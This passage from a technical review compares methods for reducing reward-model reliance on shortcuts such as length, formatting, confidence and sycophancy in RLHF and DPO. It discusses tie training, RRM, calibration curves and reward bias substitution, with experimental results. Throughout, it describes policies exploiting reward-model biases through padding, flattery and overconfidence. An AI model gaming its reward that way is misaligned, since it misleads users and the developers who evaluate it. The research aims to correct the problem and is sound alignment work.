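where $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. If removing the formatting cuts a lead from 1.2 to 0.5 points, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the pair counts for 0.3 of an ordinary one. The regularised training in reWordBench pushes the scores of a response and its paraphrase together, whereas DynaCF only changes how much each pair counts.

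Of the two causes, the method mainly reduces a feature's average advantage. It lowers the weight of pairs whose winner depends on formatting and keeps most of the weight on pairs in which plain text beat formatted text. As the model relies less on formatting, the weights rise again.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
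| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

*Accuracy on RM-Bench after training on HelpSteer3 preferences.*

The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 50.0 to 41.1 points for the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36.0 for the larger one, but both gaps are still wide. The 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on all the HelpSteer3 data had a gap of 17.5 points without correction, so model size may matter more than the reweighting.

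The smaller model's overall accuracy depended heavily on when the sensitivity scores were computed. Ordinary training gave 69.0%. Accuracy was 66.4% with scores computed once before training, 67.7% with scores computed once after a short warm-up, and 73.1% with scores updated throughout training. Before training, a reward model has no settled preferences, so its sensitivity to edits is a poor predictor of which pairs will later lead it to learn a shortcut.

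The sensitivity score ignores the direction of a change, which could be a problem for a reward model that underrates long answers, as some recent ones do. Trimming a long chosen response would raise its reward, so the pair would lose weight, even though pairs in which the longer response won are the ones that could correct the model's bias against length.

### Splitting the model's internal representation

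*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to separate quality from shortcuts without a list of shortcuts or any edits. An encoder splits the reward model's internal representation $h$ into two parts, $z^c$ for whatever determines the true reward and $z^{nc}$ for everything else. The score depends only on $z^c$.

Four pressures on the encoder are supposed to put the right information in each part:

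- The Bradley-Terry loss makes $z^c$ useful for predicting raters' choices.
- A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ carries about $h$, so details that add little to the prediction should drop out.
- A second output layer tries to predict the choices from $z^{nc}$. Training reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to remove whatever makes that prediction possible.
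- A decoder has to reconstruct $h$ from both parts together, which discourages the encoder from simply deleting information.

These pressures separate information that predicts choices from information that does not, but shortcuts also predict choices in the training data. If longer responses usually win, the second output layer can use length to predict the winner, so the encoder has to remove length from $z^{nc}$. The decoder still needs length, so the encoder would naturally put it in $z^c$, where it can affect the score.

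Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in ODIN by supervising the length output directly. They cite a result that a model cannot learn to separate factors without either supervision or built-in assumptions. In the factored model, the most relevant assumption seems to be that shortcuts add less to the prediction than quality does, so the limit on information removes them first. This assumption is plausible for weak shortcuts but doubtful for strong ones.

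The researchers tested the method on mathematics, with a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on dialogue, with the hh-rlhf dataset. They report more accurate reward models, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and sycophantic wording than with standard training. These results suggest that the method removes some shortcuts, but they do not show that $z^c$ contains only what determines quality, because it could still contain shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

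### Adding responses to other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind developed RRM, which also works without a list of shortcuts. It assumes that quality depends on the prompt and that shortcuts such as length, bold type or a stock opening do not. Singhal and colleagues had already reduced the correlation between reward and length by ranking responses to the right prompt above responses to other prompts. RRM extends this idea and adds pairs labelled as ties.

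For each prompt, the method takes its own chosen and rejected responses and the responses to two other prompts picked at random. These six responses form 15 pairs:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs wins, even if raters had rejected it.
- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

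Suppose chosen responses are on average 40 words longer than rejected ones. In two of the eight mixed pairs, the prompt's chosen response beats another prompt's rejected one, so the winner is on average 40 words longer. In two others, the prompt's rejected response beats another prompt's chosen one, so the winner is on average 40 words shorter. The remaining four compare chosen with chosen or rejected with rejected, so the average difference is zero. The ties have no winner, so they add no length advantage. If training used all 15 pairs equally, the winner's average length advantage would fall from 40 words to under three.

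The same cancellation applies to any feature that does not depend on the prompt, even one nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues applied the method to a model built on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads both responses together, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also trained two policies with DPO, one using the ordinary reward model and one using the corrected one. The corrected model's policy scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.27 for the ordinary model's policy, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%.

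These gains may not all come from relying less on shortcuts. The mixed pairs also train the model to score responses on whether they answer the question, which could raise accuracy even if length still affected scores as much as before. A test that varied style while keeping relevance fixed would separate the two effects.

The labelling rules can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable for its prompt. If someone asks for help with a crime and the rejected response gives it, the rules rank that response above harmless text about something else. The rules also treat two off-topic responses as tied, even if one is fluent and the other garbled, which weakens the reward for fluency along with the reward for length. RRM is also poorly suited to removing a preference for agreeing with the user, because its rules target only features that don't depend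 on the prompt.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a more direct use of ties. Without changing the loss function, they add training pairs of responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in some shortcut, and label the winner at random.

Training on ties with random labels reduces the weight a reward model already gives to a shortcut such as length. Both responses in a tie have the same quality, so quality does not affect the updates. Suppose the model scores the longer response one point higher. If the longer response is labelled as better, the update widens the gap with strength 0.27, which is $1-\sigma(1)$. If the shorter one is labelled as better, the update narrows the gap with strength 0.73. Since both labels are equally likely, the gap shrinks over many ties until it reaches zero.

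In the model with two features, let $t$ be the share of ties in the training data and $S$ the average squared length difference within them. The weight on length becomes

$$w_\ell = \frac{2(1-t)\,(A\,m_\ell - C\,m_q)}{A\big[(1-t)B + tS\big] - (1-t)\,C^2}$$

With the earlier numbers, $m_\ell = 0.2$, 30% ties and $S = 5$, the weight on length falls from 0.24 to 0.07, and the weight on quality rises from 0.53 to 0.58. Ties with a large difference in length help most, because $S$ appears only in the denominator. The method shrinks a learned penalty on length in the same way as a learned preference for it.

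Training on ties only pushes the reward model towards indifference to a feature, unlike training on the rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. In a post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers acknowledge that pairs in which the feature always loses reduce its weight more per example. But building such pairs requires a feature that someone can name and measure. A varied set of ties also weakens features that nobody has identified, as long as those features differ between the two responses in some of the pairs.

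Moya and colleagues tested training with ties on a small neural network whose inputs mixed useful and spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlations at test time, accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

They then used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and lobby size did not affect a hotel's value, but they had a 0.99 correlation with it in training.

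| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the ties' content. The 87% is surprising because a model that relied a little on irrelevant details should do worse when their correlation reverses than when it disappears. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the ties may have overcorrected for some details.

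The researchers can find near-ties between hotels by calculation because a formula gives each hotel's value. This is harder for real responses, such as essays or medical advice, because someone has to judge whether two responses are equally good, and that judge may also favor the shortcut. Suppose a judge calls two responses equal when one is 100 words longer but half a point worse in quality. Training the reward model to score them equally then pushes it to copy the judge's bias, treating 100 extra words as worth half a point of quality.

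A commenter on the post raised a version of this objection, and the researchers accepted that ties cannot make a model better than the best judgment available. Ties can still help if a careful judge finds them and hasty raters supply the ordinary labels, because training would then reduce the model's reliance on features that sway only the hasty raters. Finding ties may also be safer than asking the careful judge to pick a winner between two nearly equal responses, since shortcuts are most likely to determine the choice when the responses are close.

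### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore pick the ties that should most reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts.

They first train a model on ordinary pairs. To build a pool of ties, they take the chosen response from an ordinary pair and make a copy with different irrelevant features, for example without its emojis. The trained model then scores both versions. The simplest rule, which they call pure margin selection, keeps the ties with the largest absolute gap $m$ between the two scores. They then train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

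For linear models, they prove that this is the best rule that uses only the gaps, at least on average and for small numbers of ties. The proof assumes that the differences between versions follow a bell-shaped distribution resembling the one in the ordinary data. The expected reduction in reliance is then proportional to

$$m\tanh(m/2)$$

so a tie with a gap of 2 is worth about 12 ties with a gap of 0.5. A more expensive rule estimates each tie's effect from gradients and from the curvature of the loss. It can detect ties that would increase reliance, which the size of the gap alone cannot show.

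| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

*Accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when the irrelevant features favour the wrong answer.*

In the emoji task, the safer of two responses was always the right choice, and it usually had more emojis than the other in training but fewer in the test. The rule that selects ties with less compute did about as well as the one that uses more on the hotel task, and better on the emoji task. In a small neural reward model, 500 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 1,500 random ones. This advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the pool, because any rule that selects the whole pool picks the same ties.

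Selecting the ties with the largest score gaps is riskier in less controlled data. If an edit accidentally removes a useful caveat along with the emojis, a good reward model should score the two versions differently. This false tie would have a large gap, so the rule would tend to keep it, and training would teach the model to ignore the caveat. The hotel and emoji tasks are designed to make such accidents rare. The researchers say that using the method on natural preference data still requires edits that preserve quality and a principled way to decide how many ties to use.

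### What a developer has to know in advance

| Method | List of shortcuts | Way to edit them | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes, with a measurement | No | No correlation across a batch means no reliance |
| PRISM | Yes, with measurements | No | The same, for its correlation penalty |
| DynaCF | Implicit in the editing rules | Yes | Edits leave quality unchanged |
| Factored model | No | No | Shortcuts predict choices less well than quality does |
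| RRM | No | No | Quality depends on the prompt, and rejected responses are acceptable |
| Ties found by a judge | No | No | The judge can recognise equal quality |
| Selective Tie Learning, as tested | Implicit in the edit | Yes | Edits leave quality unchanged |

A method that doesn't need a list of shortcuts still defines what counts as one. For RRM, a shortcut is anything about a response that doesn't depend on the prompt. For the factored model, it is whatever adds too little to the prediction, and for the method that uses ties, it is any difference the judge considers irrelevant. If the definition is wrong, the method removes something useful or leaves a shortcut in place, and without a list the developer may not notice.

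A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty for length, because it is easy to count words and check the result within each prompt. Confidence and flattery are harder to isolate. A regular expression can delete "certainly", but how certain a response should sound depends on whether it is right, so an edit that changes its confidence may also change its quality. Ties seem better suited to such features if the judge can check the facts, since two responses can be equally accurate and well calibrated but differ in flattery or flourish.

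The methods can't be ranked from the published results because they were tested differently. Chen and colleagues measured correlation with length on OpenAssistant, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, and *DynaCF* used RM-Bench with different base models. The experiments with ties used invented hotels and planted emojis. A fair comparison would require training one base model on one preference dataset with each method, then measuring reliance on several shortcuts across responses to the same prompt, including shortcuts that none of the methods specifically targets.

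## Does correcting one shortcut push the policy towards another?

Retraining a reward model takes data and compute, so some developers adjust its scores instead. These corrections usually target one shortcut, most often length. A correction can work as intended on an audit set and still lead to a worse policy. In one experiment, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate.

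### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction charges a fixed price for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured length $\ell$ in characters and set $\alpha$ to 0.001, so 1,000 extra characters lowered the score by one point.

How much a one-point penalty matters depends on the reward model. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that chosen responses outscored rejected ones by an average of 10.7 points with Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 points with AllenAI's model. A one-point penalty is therefore about a tenth of the average gap for the first model and more than a third for the second.

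Huang and colleagues applied their penalty to 33 reward models. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty changed no rankings for some models that strongly favoured long responses, while others ended up preferring short ones.

### Fitting a calibration curve

To avoid choosing a price by hand, Huang and colleagues estimate the effect of length from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

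$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y))$$

The basic version estimates $b$ at a given length by averaging the scores of responses of similar length. The main version fits a straight line around each length, giving the most weight to the responses nearest in length, then refits with less weight on outliers. Subtracting the resulting curve from the original scores gives the corrected scores.

Suppose responses of about 1,000 characters average 2.0 points and responses of about 2,000 characters average 3.5. If a 2,000-character response leads a 1,000-character one by 2.0 points, the correction subtracts the 1.5-point difference between the averages and reduces the lead to 0.5. The method needs no human labels, and fitting a curve to 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

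The correction reduced the average correlation with length to 0.02. Combined with the fixed penalty, it raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points. When Huang and colleagues chose preference pairs for DPO using corrected instead of uncorrected scores, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama 3 8B and about 7 for those based on Gemma 2 9B. The fixed penalty produced much of the same gain. In one Llama configuration, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with the curve.

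The method assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average in the data used to fit the curve. If the 2,000-character responses in the example really are better by one point, the correction removes that point along with the bias.

### Removing a direction from the internal representation

The correction in Fein and colleagues changes the reward model's internal representation $h$ of a response, just before the final layer turns it into a score. To find a direction for length, they average the representations of long correct answers and of short correct answers, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along this direction $p$:

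$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, the correction subtracts $\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$ from the score. The sign of $w \cdot p$ indicates whether the model favours or penalises length, so the same procedure can correct either error.

| Reward model | Short correct answer, before and after | Padded correct answer, before and after |
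|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |

*How often three reward models scored the correct answer to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one, before and after the correction for length.*

After the correction, padding made much less difference to accuracy, whether the model had overrated or underrated long answers. A similar correction for hedging almost eliminated the average loss of accuracy when a correct answer expressed uncertainty. On RewardBench 2, the length correction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

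Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, AllenAI's model accepted wrong suggestions 50.0% of the time before the correction and 36.2% after it. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, the share of correct suggestions that helped also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%. On mathematics questions, the correction made the model accept wrong suggestions more often. Fein and colleagues conclude that the reward model represents sycophancy and useful agreement along overlapping directions, so removing one damages the other.

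### Why a correction can fail after training

A developer fits these corrections to one collection of responses, but the policy then writes different ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyse what can go wrong. They start from a list of features $f_1, \dots, f_K$, such as length and confidence, and regress the reward model's scores on all of them using an audit set. If $g_i$ is the coefficient on feature $i$, the correction is

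$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,f_i(x,y)$$

Repeating the regression on the same audit set after the correction gives feature $i$ a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The correction will therefore always pass a check on that set.

The coefficient $g_i$ may be wrong for the policy's responses, because a reward model's preference for length can vary with length. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward includes a term $\ell + \ell^2$, where $\ell$ is length in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. When the audit responses had the same average length as the policy's, $g_i$ was 1.00. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, $g_i$ was −1.40, so the correction added a reward for length. With everything else fixed, correcting with the coefficient of 1.00 lowered the policy's true quality by 0.10, while correcting with −1.40 raised it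 by 0.14.

Even a correct coefficient can have side effects, because the features of a policy's responses are correlated. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $c_k$, and the features follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero in the starting policy's responses. Let $s_{jk}$ be the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ in those responses. After training, the optimal policy's average for feature $j$ is

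$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k s_{jk}\,c_k$$

If feature 1 is length, removing its weight changes this average by $-s_{j1}c_1/\beta$.

Suppose length, confidence and quality each have a standard deviation of one and a weight of one in the reward, and $\beta = 1$. In the policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedging takes words, and 0.3 with quality, because longer responses contain more facts. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Without a correction, training raises average confidence to 0.5 and average quality to 1.3. With a correction for length, training raises both to 1.0, so confidence rises more and quality rises less than without the correction.

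The reward for confidence is the same in both cases. The reward for length had reduced confidence by favouring long, hedged responses, and the correction removes that effect. If length and confidence were positively correlated, correcting for length would reduce both. Whether correcting one shortcut strengthens another therefore depends on how the two are correlated in the policy's writing.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

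Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, $\pi$ trained on the original reward and $\pi'$ trained on the corrected one. With $R$ for true quality, the comparison uses

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f_j]$$

for every shortcut $j$ on the list except the one being corrected.

| True quality | No other listed shortcut changes | Another listed shortcut changes |
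|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes changes in either direction. A length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would therefore count as a contaminated success, which seems too harsh. A developer would want to know whether the other shortcut grew or shrank.

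Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the feature was partly useful. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the correction at partial strength to tell which is the cause. If half the correction improves quality but the full correction harms it, the correction was too strong. If every partial correction does harm, the feature probably carried useful information or was correlated with something that did.

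### What audit scores can and cannot tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit set alone can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for ranking accuracy, correlation with length, and any combination of such measures, even if the audit set includes the true quality of every response. They prove it by keeping the audit set, the reward model and the correction fixed and varying only the starting policy.

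In the three-feature example below, every row has the same reward weights and the same correction for length, so the audit scores are identical.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
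| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

*The first two columns give correlations in the starting policy's responses.*

The theorem does not apply in the same way when the audit responses come from the starting policy. A developer could then, in principle, weight each response by $e^{r'/\beta}$ to estimate what training will do. But a few high-scoring responses would get most of the weight, and most reward model benchmarks use responses from other models.

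The second theorem states that the signs of $\Delta J$ and every $\Delta_j$ are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is mainly useful for specifying what to measure. It also assumes a measure of true quality and a complete list of shortcuts, and developers have neither for open-ended writing.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings the same, but it affects training in the same way as halving $\beta$. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so the policy may move more or less than before even if the rankings don't change.

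### A length penalty during training

To look for substitution in a real policy, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, then adjusts each response's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Because the group average serves as the baseline, GRPO does not need a second model to predict the expected reward.

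Each response was scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and $\lambda$ points were subtracted for every 100 tokens. Suppose four responses of 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens score 10, 11, 12 and 13 points before the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the longest response has the highest adjusted reward, 1.34. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalties are 6, 8, 10 and 12 points, which leaves scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The shortest response then has the highest adjusted reward, also 1.34.

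The researchers used prompts from UltraFeedback and trained for 600 steps, with four random seeds for each of three penalty strengths, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

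*The third row is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information.*

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Neither accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions nor the rate at which the policy gave in to a user's opinion changed significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the levels of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage.

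Lamparth and colleagues call this harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. A plausible mechanism is that hedging adds tokens, which the length penalty discourages, and this reward model also gives hedged answers lower scores. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding a hedge to correct answers cut the reward model's accuracy by 27 points. But the length penalty might discourage hedging by itself, however the reward model scores it. Training with the same penalty and a reward model whose scores are unaffected by hedging would show whether the penalty alone is enough.

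Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 0.15. Accuracy could have fallen for a different reason. For example, the policy might answer better when it writes out related facts first. In that case, the result would be mostly an overcorrection, and a milder penalty might fix it.

The size of the penalty was also chosen, not estimated from the reward model's reliance on length. This reward model had little preference for length. Its average within-prompt correlation with length was 0.13 on one set of prompts, and on school mathematics problems it was less accurate when the correct answer was padded. The penalty therefore probably overcorrected and rewarded brevity. Huang and colleagues used reward models that strongly favoured long responses. With those models, both the fixed penalty and the calibration curve reduced the loss of benchmark accuracy that DPO caused. They did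 not measure confidence, though, so their policies could still have become more overconfident.

The training run supports the claim that a length penalty can make a policy more confident and less accurate, and the four seeds make chance an unlikely explanation. The run used one small policy and one reward model, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The theory describes the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which 600 steps of GRPO may not reach.

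Sycophancy showed no clear increase in the training run with a length penalty, even though sycophantic responses can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people describing a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the verdict had no reliable link with length. A length penalty could favour the flattering responses in such data, but the training result suggests that a correlation of this kind is not enough to predict substitution.

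### Retesting two corrections with best-of-64

Fein, Lamparth and their colleagues also retested the calibration curve and the direction removal in their two papers. They used each of five reward models to select the best of 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. They fitted both corrections on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others.

The calibration curve worked very well by the pooled measure, reducing the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling compares responses to the same prompt, and the correlations within prompts do not support the same conclusion.

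| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | With curve | With direction removed | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

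*Average within-prompt correlation between reward and length, and length-adjusted win rate against the responses that the uncorrected reward model chose.*

With the curve, all four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. This is probably because the curve mixes the effect of length within a prompt with differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points per 100 words within each prompt, but scores rise by 0.5 points per 100 words across the whole collection because prompts that need long answers also get higher scores. Subtracting the curve removes 0.5 points per 100 words everywhere, so within a prompt each extra 100 words now lowers the score by 0.3 points.

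On school mathematics problems, the curve erred the opposite way. All five within-prompt correlations ended up positive, and for the four newer models they were further from zero than without a correction. This would happen if harder problems had longer solutions and lower scores, because the curve would then add points for length. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with the curve and rose to 62.8% with the direction removed.

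This comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own method. For AlpacaEval, they found the direction by contrasting the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt, but fitted the curve to all prompts together. A curve fitted after subtracting each prompt's averages might do much better, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment for corrections generally.

Removing the direction also failed for AllenAI's model. It brought the within-prompt correlation almost to zero, but the corrected model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected model's choices. Either some of the removed information was useful or another shortcut became more important. The retest did not measure other shortcuts, so it does not show which happened.

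### Thirty published methods, and the tests they lack

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing shortcuts in RLHF and DPO. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For the two corrections discussed above, the evidence of this fall comes from the retests. Another 12 reported that the quality of the policy's own responses improved, but did not measure a stated list of other shortcuts. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

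The survey therefore found too little evidence to establish that any method succeeded in the strict sense, though the 12 that produced better policies may well have done so. Many developers would still want a better policy even if it had moved towards another shortcut. The lack of data on confidence matters more, because a length correction could plausibly affect confidence.

For a paper that claims to have corrected a shortcut, Lamparth and colleagues ask for the following:

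- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting responses.
- Report how other shortcuts change in those responses, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and check that the result does not depend on each prompt's arbitrary offset.

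Best-of-N sampling takes the least compute of these tests, but it can only select responses that the starting policy already writes. A shortcut that appears after thousands of training steps could be too rare in those responses to show up among 64 samples. Both tests also need a threshold for what counts as a change, because measured differences are almost never exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the standard error.

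Measuring averages can also miss some changes. If a policy became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence could stay the same while its answers became more misleading. The policy could also come to rely more on a shortcut that nobody measured, so passing every test rules out substitution only among the measured features.
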